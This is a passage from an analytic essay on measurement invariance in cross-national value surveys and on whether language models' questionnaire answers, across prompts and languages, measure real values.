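Welzel and colleagues argued in 2021 that all of this is usually unnecessary. Welzel's index of emancipative values had failed invariance tests, and they thought the tests were at fault.

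A closed scale limits how much answers can vary when their average is near either end. On a scale from 1 to 6, answers that average 3.5 can have a standard deviation of up to 2.5, but the maximum is 1.5 if they average 5.5. When nearly everyone in a country agrees with an item, the answers have little room to vary, so they cannot covary much with answers to other items. Loadings can therefore differ between countries even if people everywhere understand the items in the same way.

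Meuleman and colleagues reply in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research* that threshold models for ordered answers already exist, so answers clustered at the top of the scale need not distort the loadings. A ceiling also cannot explain the example, because it would hold down E's average on the work statement, and that average is 1.2 points above the other two. In A the same statement averages 3.0, far from either end of the scale. The arithmetic is a good reason not to treat every failed test as evidence of a cultural misunderstanding, but it does not rule out the other causes.

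Welzel and colleagues also hold that value indices are formative, meaning that the parts make up the thing measured, as in the earlier count of good deeds. Factor models are for reflective measures, in which the latent variable causes the answers. Bratt's example of a formative measure is alcohol consumption, where beer and wine both count even if people who drink one rarely drink the other.

If independence is defined as agreement with these three statements, E comes first, with 4.6. But under this definition, E's lead no longer shows that its people care more about independence, because part of the lead comes from the jobs available to them. The definition also doesn't correct faulty parts of a measure. If "a glass" means a third of a litre in one country and half a litre in another, the totals for alcohol are not comparable, even though nobody expects beer and wine to correlate. Meuleman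 and colleagues object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative and do not discuss how hard such measures are to validate.

A formative index can also hide differences between the effects of its parts. Sokolov simulated three related attitudes, two of which raised an outcome while the third lowered it. An average of all the items had a standardised coefficient of 0.45, which was large enough to support a theory of one positive effect. The average explained 20% of the variation in the outcome, compared with 35% for the true model, and gave no sign that the third attitude lowered it.

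### Links with outside variables

Welzel judges an index mainly by whether it relates to other variables as theory predicts. In *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism* (2016), a reply to Rudnev, he complains that scholars reject indices for poor internal coherence even when they are strongly linked to their expected correlates. In the example, this standard would lead a researcher to choose the wrong score. A theory that wealth makes people value independence predicts a positive correlation between wealth and the score. The biased average correlates with wealth at 0.65, while the correct average has no correlation with it, so the researcher would keep the work statement and might drop the other two.

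Meuleman and colleagues' main reply is that validating an index through its links to outside variables already assumes comparable scores. Fischer, Karl and colleagues make a similar case in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, using two simulations and data on the "choice" index. They accept that factor analysis can mislead researchers when the data violate its assumptions, but argue that a relation that fits the theory may still come from bias.

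Large samples do not solve the problem either. Welzel and colleagues argue that individual errors cancel in national averages, but this is true only of random errors. A million respondents in E would still average 5.4 on the work statement.

Sokolov's simulations show that a shared bias can inflate correlations between national averages. Two simulated attitudes correlated at 0.25, both among individuals and among the averages of 100 countries. Sokolov then gave each country a small bias on both attitudes, so that countries with a high bias on one tended to have a high bias on the other. The correlation between national averages rose to 0.55. In *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, Welzel and Inglehart reported a similar gap for two parts of the emancipative values index, which correlated at 0.22 among individuals and 0.62 among countries. They took it as evidence that weak correlations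 within countries don't matter. The simulation shows that bias alone could produce such a gap, though it doesn't prove them wrong.

The damage in real data can be much smaller. Sokolov repeated an analysis in which people in countries with higher "choice" scores were less willing to fight for their country. Raw averages overstated this relation by about 13% compared with averages from an approximately invariant model, too little to change the conclusion.

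Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert answered both sets of critics in *Against the Mainstream* (2023). They claim to show, with a mathematical proof and an illustration, that unequal averages on closed scales can alone produce failed tests, so a failure is inconclusive when groups differ widely. They add that failing the test has not harmed the emancipative values index, which still explains and predicts what it should. The first point is reasonable. The second again relies on links to outside variables, and in the example those links look strong because of the bias.

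### Fairness to individuals and claims about societies

Kusano and colleagues (2025), in *The mismeasure of culture*, object to the tests on different grounds. Invariance testing grew out of concern for fairness when employers or universities select individuals, and they argue that its assumptions rarely suit comparisons of societies. They would instead validate a scale by how it relates to other variables at the level of societies, which they illustrate with a scale of how fair people think their social system is. They prefer openly non-invariant scores to partially or approximately invariant ones.

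The test matters more obviously in selection than in ranking societies. Two applicants from A and E who care equally about independence would differ by 0.8 points on average, and a firm that used the score would treat the applicant from A unfairly. A ranking of societies denies nobody a job, but the claim that "people in E value independence more than people in A" is still false, wherever the tests came from, because both countries have a true average of 4.2.

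Kusano and colleagues do ask researchers to decide in advance what is "cultural" about the thing they are measuring and to separate it from method bias, which is good advice. *The mismeasure of comparability*, a commentary on their article, also argues against using invariance as a gatekeeper, but it questions whether correlations with outside indices can separate culture from bias. In the commentary's simulation, shifted intercepts made country-level correlations weaker and less stable. They inflated the correlations when the bias ran in the same direction as the construct and suppressed them when it ran in the opposite direction.

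A change to the example produces all three effects. Suppose true concern for independence does rise with wealth, by 0.2 points per step, which makes the true correlation 0.65.

| Bias in the average score | Correlation with wealth |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| Unrelated to wealth (−0.2, 0.4, 0, −0.4 and 0.2 from A to E) | 0.54 |
| Rises by 0.2 per step | 0.86 |
| Falls by 0.2 per step | 0 |

A researcher who sees a correlation of 0.54 cannot tell from it whether the bias is large or small, or which way it runs.

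### When simple averages are good enough

Bratt takes the more practical view that invariance is valuable but a simple average may still describe countries well. The data come from 546,954 respondents in 39 countries, who answered the European Social Survey's questions on social and political trust between 2002 and 2024. For each kind of trust, Bratt averaged the three items by country and compared the results with scores from the alignment method. Within each survey round, the two sets of country scores correlated at 0.983 or higher, even though the exact tests had rejected scalar invariance.

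The agreement did not always hold for changes over time. For political trust in Belgium, the correlation across rounds was only 0.79. Simple averages also made the results look too certain. In the latest round, the confidence intervals for political trust overlapped in 5.5% of country comparisons with averages and 10.1% with alignment. Bratt therefore recommends simple averages for describing countries, after checking them against another method, but not for more advanced analyses.

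The next table shows how reassuring a correlation of 0.98 is. The bias in the example's average score is the same in every row, but the number of statements causing it varies from one to three. As before, true concern for independence is unrelated to wealth.

| Statements that shift with wealth | Scalar test | Simple averages and wealth | Alignment scores and wealth | Simple averages and alignment scores |
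|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, by 0.6 per step | Fails | 0.65 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Two, by 0.3 per step | Fails | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.98 |
| All three, by 0.2 per step | Passes | 0.65 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

Comparing the two methods reveals the problem when one statement is at fault, but when two are, the methods agree almost perfectly and both give wrong scores. High agreement therefore shows that the choice of method makes little difference, but the scores could still be wrong.

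Bratt found a real example of the case in the last row. During the pandemic, nine of 31 countries let people fill in the trust questions themselves instead of answering an interviewer. Reported trust fell in those countries and recovered in the next round, probably because people give more socially desirable answers to an interviewer. The alignment test did not detect this change. Among the 23 countries that took part in all three rounds, it flagged 6.9% of the parameters for social trust in the pandemic round, fewer than in the round before (7.6%) or after (11.4%).

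The psychometricians Robitzsch and Lüdtke, whom Bratt cites among the critics, argue that averages can be compared without scalar invariance. A medical treatment can have an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others, and two countries can have an average difference over a set of items even if the difference varies from item to item. Partial invariance and alignment discount the items with the most unusual differences, and so change what the questionnaire measures. Robitzsch and Lüdtke would exclude an item only if non-statistical evidence showed that its unusual difference was unrelated to the construct.

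On this view, E's lead of 0.2 over C is the average difference on these three statements, and nothing is wrong with it. But the lead depends on which statements the questionnaire includes. Adding a second statement about work would raise it to 0.4, and dropping the work statement would change it to −0.2. So the argument works for a fixed set of items that people care about in its own right, such as a school curriculum. It is less convincing for values, where researchers usually pick a few of the hundreds of items they could have written and then draw conclusions about the value in general.

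The disagreement depends on the cause of the shift. If a translator chose too warm a phrase for "choosing one's own work", both sides would remove or correct the item. If people in E agree more because choosing work is part of what independence means in their lives, removing the item would discard a real difference. Sokolov makes this argument about the homosexuality question, where low scores in several Muslim-majority countries still reflect low acceptance. The ratings look the same in either case, so researchers need interviews, bilingual trials or data on the suspected cause to identify why the shift occurred.

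### Three uses in AI

Ranking countries by how well a language model's answers fit them needs the most comparability, as with the Schwartz surveys. Suppose a model rates all three statements 4.6. It is 0.4 points from the true averages of both A and E, but the overall averages make it look biased towards rich countries, because it matches E's exactly and is 0.8 points from A's. It matches E's only because it is 0.4 too high on two statements and 0.8 too low on the third, and these differences cancel out. The model is also closer to C than to E on every statement. A developer whose data have failed the scalar test can still report results like this one, where every item gives the same order.

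A developer can certify a classifier in several languages without invariance between them if the developer claims only that it agrees with local annotators. Each language can then be tested separately, against labels from its own speakers, and given its own cut-off. This requires good labels within each language.

A claim that the classifier applies one standard everywhere does require equal thresholds. In the earlier example of two groups of annotators, the thresholds for "loyalty" were 0 and 0.8. If the strength of loyalty in the texts follows a standard normal distribution, 29% of them lie between these thresholds. A classifier that followed the first group perfectly would label all of these texts "loyalty", and most annotators in the second group would disagree. *Advancing measurement validity in clinical and dynamic psychology* likewise notes that, without comparability, one cut-off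 misclassifies different groups of patients in different ways. Separate cut-offs fix the disagreement, but the developer can no longer compare how often loyalty appears in the two languages.

Describing disagreement requires the fewest assumptions. If 68% of one group and 39% of another label the same story "loyalty", those figures hold whatever caused the difference, and a dataset can include both for every text. Bratt also suggests using non-invariant data to test whether a relation holds within each country separately, for example whether more religious annotators apply "purity" more often. Neither use supports the claim that the second group cares less about loyalty.

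## Checking that a model's answers to value questions measure a value

Psychologists trust Schwartz's questionnaire because people who rate one tradition item highly tend to rate the others highly, and because people's scores help predict other things about them. Neither finding necessarily holds for a language model. The model's training data may have included the questionnaire, and its developers have usually trained it to describe itself in certain ways. Meyer and colleagues also point out that some items in human questionnaires, such as "I like to go to parties", assume that the respondent has a body or a will of its own.

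Researchers compare models with countries directly. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) gave ten American and ten Chinese models the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire and ethical questions from the World Values Survey, and concluded that US values persist in the Chinese models. Such a comparison assumes measurement invariance between people and models. For example, a person and a model that care equally about loyalty would have the same expected answer to each loyalty item. Surveys of people often lack invariance even between countries.

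The study measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two sets of answers. Suppose a country's averages on four items are 4.2, 3.8, 3.0 and 4.4, and a model answers 5 to all of them. Unless researchers centre the answers first, the cosine is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1, even though the model has expressed no priorities.

It is therefore not enough for a model's average answers to match people's. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) also compares how answers to different questions correlate in people and in models. But a model's correlations are calculated across repeated runs, which differ mostly because of sampling noise, so a mismatch with people's correlations is hard to interpret.

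### A pair of items that separates trait from bias

Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by treating each of their 56 models as one respondent. Their 29 instruments were the five scales of the personality inventory described earlier and 24 measures of risk-taking, some of which were tasks such as choosing between lotteries. They compared the models' answers with those of 20,993 people on personality and 1,507 people on risk.

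Their method depends on pairs of items like "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool". On a scale from 1 to 5 with a midpoint of 3, let t be how anxious a respondent is relative to the midpoint, and b the respondent's habit of choosing high or low numbers whatever the item. Leaving out random error,

answer to "I worry about things" = 3 + t + b

answer to "I keep my cool" = 3 − t + b

An anxious person without a habit of choosing high numbers (t = 1, b = 0) answers 4 and 2. A model with that habit but no leaning either way (t = 0, b = 1) answers 4 and 4. The two look equally anxious on the first item alone. Half the difference between the two answers gives t, and half their sum, minus 3, gives b.

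The same logic works across many respondents. Differences in t move the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while differences in b move them together. Before researchers flip the scoring of the reversed items, the two averages should therefore correlate negatively if respondents differ mainly in the trait. In people, the correlations ranged from −0.82 to −0.69 across the five personality traits. In models, they ranged from 0.61 to 0.81. With enough items to average out random error,

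share of variance due to bias = (1 + correlation) / 2

For neuroticism, the correlation was −0.82 in people and 0.68 in models, which gives shares of 9% and 84%. The same formula gives the earlier ranges for all five traits (9–16% and 81–90%).

These are shares of the differences between respondents, so they could be high just because models hardly differ in personality. The models' estimated traits do cluster near the midpoint, but the open-weight models' biases were also larger than people's in absolute terms. The ten proprietary models were closer to people. Their typical bias matched the human median on two traits and was about double it on two others.

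The bias also makes questionnaires look reliable. On instruments with few or no reversed items, Cronbach's alpha for the models reached 0.85 to 0.96, which researchers would normally take as a sign of a coherent trait. On balanced instruments, consistency among items fell to about zero. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reversed items correlated with this consistency at −0.95 in models and −0.41 in people. A high alpha on the Portrait Values Questionnaire or the second Moral Foundations Questionnaire is therefore weak evidence that a model has values, because a tendency to agree raises every score on both.

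Centering partly protects value research by removing any bias that adds the same amount to every rating. But Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was less stable between kinds of instrument than within one, so researchers cannot estimate the bias from a personality test and subtract it from value ratings.

### Noise from repeated runs and reworded prompts

The ten survey questions that Nguyen and Ahmad put to 12 models place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis of this map runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from an emphasis on survival to one on self-expression. Each model answered in 30 prompt wordings, which combined three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten ways of telling the model to answer as a human being. With one wording, each model also answered ten times with different random seeds where its provider allowed this. For each model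 and question, they calculated

noise-to-signal ratio = (SD across seeds + SD across wordings) / SD of the models' averages

where SD is the standard deviation. The ratio was above 1 for 42% of the usable pairs of model and question, as mentioned earlier, and above 2 for 12%. Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units on the map, which is comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B by just 0.1.

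The denominator, which Nguyen and Ahmad call the "cultural signal", is only the spread between the models in the study. Suppose a model's noise on a ten-point question is 0.5. If the models' averages have a standard deviation of 1, its ratio is 0.5. If the standard deviation is 0.25, its ratio is 2, although its answers are just as consistent. If all the models firmly agreed that divorce is acceptable, that would be a clear result, but the high ratio would count as noise. Adding one model with very different answers would lower the other models' ratios and make them look reliable. To compare models with countries, researchers should divide by the spread between countries.

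Adding the standard deviations in the numerator also overstates the noise, because two independent sources with standard deviations of 0.3 combine to about 0.42, not 0.6. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the sum as an upper limit. The ratio describes a single administration, and averaging over many wordings would reduce the noise. So the 42% is not the share of questions on which models lack a stable answer. The shifts on the map are stronger evidence because they do not depend on the spread between models.

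A low ratio can also mislead. The question about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a median ratio of only 0.57, partly because four models always chose the top of the scale. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its answer for 25 of the 29 other wordings.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, used the more suitable yardstick, the variation between countries. They gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered, then reversed the order of the options or asked for an option's text instead of its number. These changes often moved a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between countries, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may answer more consistently.

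Khan and colleagues also asked the models to answer as people from particular countries. On average, the models' answers were 6.1 times as far from the human answers as the countries' answers were from one another. A prompt optimised on half of the questions reduced this ratio to 1.9, but another country's answers would still have been a better guess than the model's imitation. Both figures probably exaggerate the failure, because a country's result summarises many people's answers and so tends to lie near the middle of the scale, while a model picks one option.

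Their last experiment retested an earlier finding that GPT-4o values lives in some countries more than in others. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale that forced a choice, but it chose "no preference" in every comparison when they added a neutral midpoint. Neither format settles whether GPT-4o values lives unequally, because a forced choice can exaggerate a slight preference, and choosing the midpoint may be a trained response to a sensitive question.

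### A sturdier design

*GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) replaces survey questions with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible actions. Each scenario combines one of seven themes, one of four roles and one of eight aspects of value. The model's role is to advise someone, act as an agent, choose on a person's behalf or judge someone else's behaviour. The model's score is the share of its choices at the secular or "emancipative" end, which favours autonomy and equality over obedience.

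On average, the 20 models chose the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time as agents and 80% of the time when judging others. Their ranking was more stable than chance would predict, especially at the top and bottom, but some models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places. The average correlation between the rankings in two roles was 0.65 on the emancipative axis and 0.35 on the secular one. Didenko and colleagues therefore reject invariance across conditions and defend only the broad ranking. They also decline to place models on the map of countries, because a share of choices and a country's factor score are in different units.

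Even the broad ranking has a weakness. The two options always appeared in the same order, and of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify, 129 had the secular or emancipative action second. Take a model with no preference between the actions that picks the second option 70% of the time. Its expected score on those scenarios is

(129/141) × 0.7 + (12/141) × 0.3 ≈ 0.67

A model without this habit would score 0.50. The first would rank higher in every role and theme, so a stable habit could explain some of the ranking's stability. A pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its records omit the sample size and effect size. The benchmark also uses only one prompt template, and no people have answered it.

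### Whether the answers predict behaviour

A steady answer is useful only if it helps predict what the model does elsewhere. The best evidence that it can comes from *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026), which tested 35 versions of open-weight models on 5,144 situations. The models rated possible responses one at a time, then chose between pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. All 17 versions with enough usable answers tended to choose the response they had rated higher, typically about 73% of the time with ties counted as half. Ten of the 17 met all the study's criteria for a result that holds across its four collections of situations.

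This shows that ratings predict choices among the same written responses. Predicting what a model writes by itself is much harder. In the same study, a model's profile on the 40-item Schwartz questionnaire was almost unrelated to the values in its free answers (a median rank correlation of 0.04 in 14 versions). Other models scored the free answers and often disagreed about individual texts, so measurement error may partly explain the low correlation.

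In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 real queries, each with five ready-made responses, and measured the probability that eight open-weight models assigned to each response. Earlier research had already linked the responses to values through people's ratings, so the study did not need a scorer. Rankings of the ten values from two versions of the Schwartz questionnaire correlated with each other at 0.74, but they correlated with rankings from the response probabilities at only about 0.3.

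Song and colleagues think that models recognise what a questionnaire item measures and answer accordingly. When asked, the models could usually match questionnaire items to the right value, but they could almost never do this for the responses to queries. Telling a model to answer as an old or a right-wing person also shifted its questionnaire answers much as age and politics do in Europeans, but did not shift its response probabilities in this way. A questionnaire may therefore be a poor way to validate a simulated population.

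The correlation may also be low because the probabilities are too poor a measure of values for anything to correlate with them. Responses linked to the same value were no more alike in probability than randomly grouped ones. Song and colleagues reply that people's ratings of the same responses did group by value, though weakly, and that people's questionnaire scores predicted which responses they identified with. But when people say that a response resembles their own thinking, that is also self-report, so their test was easier than the models'.

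Models' descriptions of their own habits can fail to match their behavior even when the questionnaire is written for models. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) used 300 items about habits that models have, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. The answers formed five highly consistent scales. Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' writing. On average, self-reports and human ratings correlated at 0.09. The highest correlation was 0.40, for wordiness, but with only 25 models even that could be chance. For caution, which people rated most reliably, the correlation was −0.14. The study measured habits of style and conduct, not values, but its mismatch can't be explained by items written for people.

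*Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports that the values humans and models say they hold correspond weakly to the values they act on. A fair test therefore compares the gap between a model's stated and enacted values with the gap in people on the same tasks, rather than with perfect consistency.

### The minimum checks

Before interpreting a model's answers as values, researchers should at least do the following.

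| Check | What to do | What to report |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Ask each question at least ten times at the settings users will have | Spread of answers, next to the spread between countries |
| Paraphrases | Fix several wordings and tones in advance, including the survey's own | Average and range across wordings |
| Reversed items | Word half the items for each value so that agreement counts against it | Correlation between the two halves before reversal |
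| Option order | Present the options in both directions | Share of answers that change |
| Refusals | Count them for each question and leave them missing | Refusal rate by question |
| Outside criterion | Have people rate the model's free answers to realistic requests | Correlation with the questionnaire scores, in models and in people |

A reversed version of "Obeying all the laws is important to her" could be "She sees nothing wrong with breaking a law that gets in her way", which avoids a simple "not". Researchers should test such items on people first, since a person can respect the law and still excuse a particular offence.

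Models rarely refuse questions at random. In Nguyen and Ahmad's study, Llama 3.1-8B never answered the questions on homosexuality and abortion, two of the topics on which countries differ most. Rewording a question to avoid refusals can also change the results. After one model refused one of the survey's questions, Nguyen and Ahmad reworded it to ask about "the role of God". The median noise ratio for that question was 1.45 with the new wording and 0.95 with the survey's own wording.

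The first five checks need only 4,000 short answers per model for ten questions, each asked in a normal and a reversed version, with two option orders, ten wordings and ten runs. The outside criterion takes more work because it needs human raters, and using another model instead is risky. Contreras found that models' self-reports of how helpful and engaged they were correlated at 0.53 with ratings by language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. A team that had used only the model raters would have concluded that its questionnaire worked.

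## Separating language from culture in a model's moral judgments

A model that gives consistent answers in English may judge the same story differently in Chinese. The difference may not reflect Chinese norms, because translating a prompt changes several things at once. In a story about a man who reports his brother, the translator may have chosen a harsher verb. The model may understand Chinese less well than English, and it will probably write out its reasoning in Chinese too. It may guess that the user lives in China and tailor its answer to people there. Or it may have learned from Chinese texts a different view of what brothers owe each other, which is what most people would mean by a cultural difference.

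Any of these could produce the same gap between the English and Chinese answers, so researchers have to change them one at a time.

### How language affects bilingual people

People's moral judgments also depend on the language of the question, which psychologists call the foreign-language effect. In 2014, Albert Costa and colleagues gave people trolley dilemmas in either their native language or a foreign language. In the larger of two experiments, 18% of those who read the footbridge dilemma in their native language said they would push a man to his death to save five others, compared with 44% of those who read it in a foreign language. When people only had to flip a switch, about 80% said they would do so in either language.

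Some participants were Spanish speakers who had learned English, and the others were English speakers who had learned Spanish. Each language was native to one group and foreign to the other, so a harsher verb in one version could not explain the overall difference. If Costa and colleagues had tested only the Spanish speakers, they would have found more approval of pushing when the dilemma was in English, and might have attributed it to the culture of English-speaking countries.

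In 2017, Sayuri Hayakawa and colleagues reported six experiments on why people's moral judgments change when they use a foreign language. Using a foreign language weakened people's reluctance to break a rule against killing, but it did not make them care more about the number of lives saved. A likely reason is that words learned in a classroom carry less emotion. Meta-analyses by Circi and colleagues in 2021 and by Stankovic and colleagues in 2022 support the effect, but it varies among bilinguals.

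Bilinguals also describe themselves differently depending on the language of a questionnaire. In 2006, Nairán Ramírez-Esparza and colleagues found that Spanish–English bilinguals scored higher on extraversion, agreeableness and conscientiousness in English than in Spanish. English speakers in the United States differed from Spanish speakers in Mexico in the same way. The researchers concluded that bilinguals switch between cultural outlooks when they switch languages. But both comparisons used the same two versions of the questionnaire. If the English items on extraversion are easier to agree with than the Spanish ones, bilinguals and monolinguals will both look more extraverted in English.

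In a 2005 study of students in 24 countries, Anne-Wil Harzing gave about half of them a questionnaire in English and the rest one in their own language. Answers differed less between countries when the students responded in English. A bilingual trial of a translation can therefore detect both faulty wording and any effect the language itself has on how people present themselves.

### Crossing prompt language with cultural framing

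Researchers can use a factorial design, which tests every combination of two or more factors, to separate the effect of a model's language from the effect of its inference about the user. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* tests six conditions by combining English or Chinese prompts with the instruction "You are from China", the instruction "You are from the USA" or no stated nationality. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) also crosses the two languages with American, Chinese or no cultural prompting.

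Suppose a model labels the report to the police a betrayal in 60% of runs in English and 50% in Chinese when the prompts state no nationality. If the gap disappears once both prompts name the same country, the language probably affected the answers by changing whose view the model inferred it should give. If the gap remains, the cause must be something else, such as the wording or the reasoning language. A strong instruction can also mask other effects of language, so a gap that disappears is weaker evidence than one that remains.

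In *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), Bulté and Rigouts Terryn tested ten models and found that naming a cultural perspective in the prompt brought their answers closer to those of people in the country than prompting in the matching language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the culture in an English prompt. If prompting in a language gave a model access to its speakers' values, the combination would probably have done better.

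The way a prompt mentions a country also affects a model's answers. A prompt can state that the user lives in Japan, tell the model to answer as a Japanese person, or ask how people in Japan would answer. *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* compares these with a prompt that changes only the language, using GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two other models on 101 questions derived from the World Values Survey. Mentioning a country often changed the answers a great deal, but did not always bring them closer to those of people who live there. A large change therefore does not show that the model represents those people's views accurately.

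*Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (Zhong, Yun and Sun, 2024) found that older models such as Llama 2 also expressed different values in Chinese and English, though their values were fairly consistent within each language. Values also differed substantially between small and large versions of the same model. Since the small and large versions of Llama 2 do not come from different cultures, this suggests that ability can affect value scores.

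*MCEval* (Huang, Yang and Zhang, 2025) tests models on 13 cultures, each in 13 languages. One question describes a Japanese guest who gives a clock at a birthday party in China, where this is considered unlucky, and asks whether the gift respects the friend's traditions. The answer should change in a version where the guest brings tea, but not in one where the guest is American. DeepSeek-V3 answered questions about Chinese customs best in Chinese, while Llama-3.3-70B did best in English for most cultures. The best language for asking about a custom therefore depends partly on the model's training.

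*Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) reports that models' moral judgments differ between languages when a case is ambiguous, but that these differences collapse when the prompt spells out the details. Its explanation is that models learn different expectations of institutions from, say, Danish and Bengali texts, and use them to fill in what is missing. This is possible, but small accidents of wording are also more likely to change the verdict when a case is ambiguous. Researchers could test for this by comparing the differences between languages with the differences between several English rewordings of the same ambiguous case.

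Even a shift that reflects culture rather than language may be unwelcome. Bui and colleagues asked 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States whether a model should give the same medical answer in every language. Anthropologists preferred answers adapted to the culture, while medical professionals and language-technology researchers were divided.

### Story language and reasoning language

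When a user writes in Chinese, a model usually both reads and reasons in Chinese. Li and colleagues separated the two in their study of English and Chinese dilemmas. Nine models judged each story in all four combinations of story language and reasoning language. An invented example shows what this adds:

| Share of narrators condemned | Reasoning in English | Reasoning in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Story in English | 40% | 33% |
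| Story in Chinese | 37% | 29% |

A study that always uses the same language for the story and the reasoning would measure only the 40% in English and the 29% in Chinese, a gap of 11 points. In the full table, switching the reasoning to Chinese lowers the rate by 7 points for English stories and 8 for Chinese ones, an average of 7.5. Switching the story to Chinese lowers it by 3 points when the reasoning is in English and 4 when it is in Chinese, an average of 3.5.

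The real results looked similar. On the Reddit stories, changing the story language moved a model's condemnation rate by 3.5 points on average, and changing the reasoning language moved it by 7.2. On the stories from the Chinese collection, the figures were 3.3 and 6.9 points.

These are averages of absolute differences, which ignore whether a rate rose or fell, so they are above zero even if language has no systematic effect. If changing the language flips 15% of a model's verdicts on 800 stories, and each flip is equally likely to go either way, the condemnation rate will still move by about 1.1 points on average. Rewording the prompt within one language could move the rate further, so the shift from rewording is the fairer baseline.

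Absolute differences can also hide what a model is reacting to. If the four cells of the table were 30%, 40%, 40% and 30%, the model would condemn more people when the languages of the story and the reasoning differ, and neither Chinese nor English would make it harsher overall. Both effects would still be 10 points. Li and colleagues therefore also looked at the direction of the changes. Reasoning in Chinese made verdicts more lenient on average in both collections. Changing the language of the story made some models harsher and others more lenient.

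The effects of story language and reasoning language look more equal when counted by individual verdicts. On the Reddit stories, changing either one altered about 18% of verdicts. On the Chinese collection, changing the story language altered 16% and changing the reasoning language altered 13%. Reasoning language shifts the overall rate more because more of its changes go in the same direction, but for a single dilemma, changing the story language is at least as likely to change the verdict.

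The claim that reasoning language matters twice as much is also too precise. The condemnation rates that Li and colleagues list for each model do not reproduce their averages. On the Reddit stories, these rates give effects of 7.2 points for story language and 11.3 for reasoning language. On the Chinese collection, the effects are 2.0 and 6.2 points, respectively. Some of the rates are also hard to reconcile with other results in the paper. For example, Grok 4's rate on the Reddit stories differs by about 19 points between reasoning languages, yet the paper reports that only 12% of its verdicts changed. Reasoning language still has the larger average effect in both the reported averages and those calculated from the listed rates.

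A few models account for much of the effect of reasoning language. Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Reddit stories with Google Translate and eight models. Changing the story language moved judgments by an average of 3.4 points, and changing the reasoning language moved them by 7.8. Ernie 4.5, from the Chinese company Baidu, moved by 28 points when its reasoning language changed. Without Ernie, the averages are 2.9 and 4.9 points. In five of the eight models, reasoning language had about the same effect as story language or a smaller one.

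The overall gap between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions was also smaller with the new translations, at 2.6 points instead of 5.6. Chance or the wording of the original translations could explain the difference.

### What the reasoning instruction changed

To control the reasoning language, Li and colleagues told each model that it was "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", or the English equivalent. This instruction assigns an identity as well as a language, so the experiment does not fully separate reasoning language from cultural framing.

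Ernie's results suggest that the identity may matter by itself. On the Chinese collection, the model never followed the instruction to reason in English about a Chinese story, yet its listed condemnation rate was 44% with that instruction and 32% when it was told to reason in Chinese. Among the six models that nearly always followed the instructions, reasoning language had an effect of 5.2 points and story language 3.5. Li and colleagues also told models to answer in Chinese but apply English moral standards, which reduced the effect without removing it.

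Less deliberation is another possible cause. The models' reasoning was about a quarter as long in Chinese, and shorter reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Researchers could test this by comparing answers of similar length, or by asking for a verdict without written reasoning.

Li and colleagues compare the models' leniency in Chinese with the foreign-language effect in people. The comparison does not fit Ernie well, because Chinese is hardly a foreign language for a model developed by a Chinese company. Testing several more languages would show whether the leniency is specific to Chinese or appears in any language other than English.

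Whatever the cause, most of the change was in strictness. Li and colleagues estimated how strongly each moral foundation influenced a model's verdicts and compared the order of the foundations across conditions, finding an average rank correlation of 0.88. The foundations kept roughly the same order of importance while the threshold for blame rose or fell. In invariance testing, this resembles a difference in intercepts more than a difference in loadings.

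Individual cases can give a different impression, but Li and colleagues chose their examples from stories where the verdict flipped and the moral considerations changed a great deal. In one Reddit story, a woman tells her parents that her brother has a secret daughter. A model condemned her in the all-English condition for violating her brother's privacy and excused her in the all-Chinese condition because she acted out of concern for the truth and for her family. The verdicts seem to contrast individual privacy with family duty, but examples selected this way do not show how common such contrasts are.

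### Lower scores in other languages

Another approach is to test whether a model agrees with speakers of the language it answers in. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) gave 13 open-weight models moral questions in six languages. On 194 dilemmas from UniMoral, they used an F1 score, which ranges from 0 to 1, to measure how well the models predicted the action that most annotators chose.

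| Language | F1 on UniMoral |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Farid and colleagues argue that translation cannot be the main reason for these differences, because UniMoral is native to all six languages. However, only its labels are native. Kumar and Jurgens, who also co-wrote *One Model, Many Morals*, machine-translated the dilemmas from English. Farid and colleagues compared embeddings of translated texts only for their other datasets, and such similarity scores can miss changes in moral wording.

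The labels may also be less reliable in some languages. Suppose a model always picks the action that most speakers of the language would choose. With UniMoral's three annotators per dilemma, the majority label will match the model's choice 97% of the time if 90% of speakers favour that action, but only 65% of the time if 60% do. The same model would therefore score much lower in a language whose speakers are more divided. Farid and colleagues could estimate this limit on accuracy by checking how well one annotator's choices predict those of the other two.

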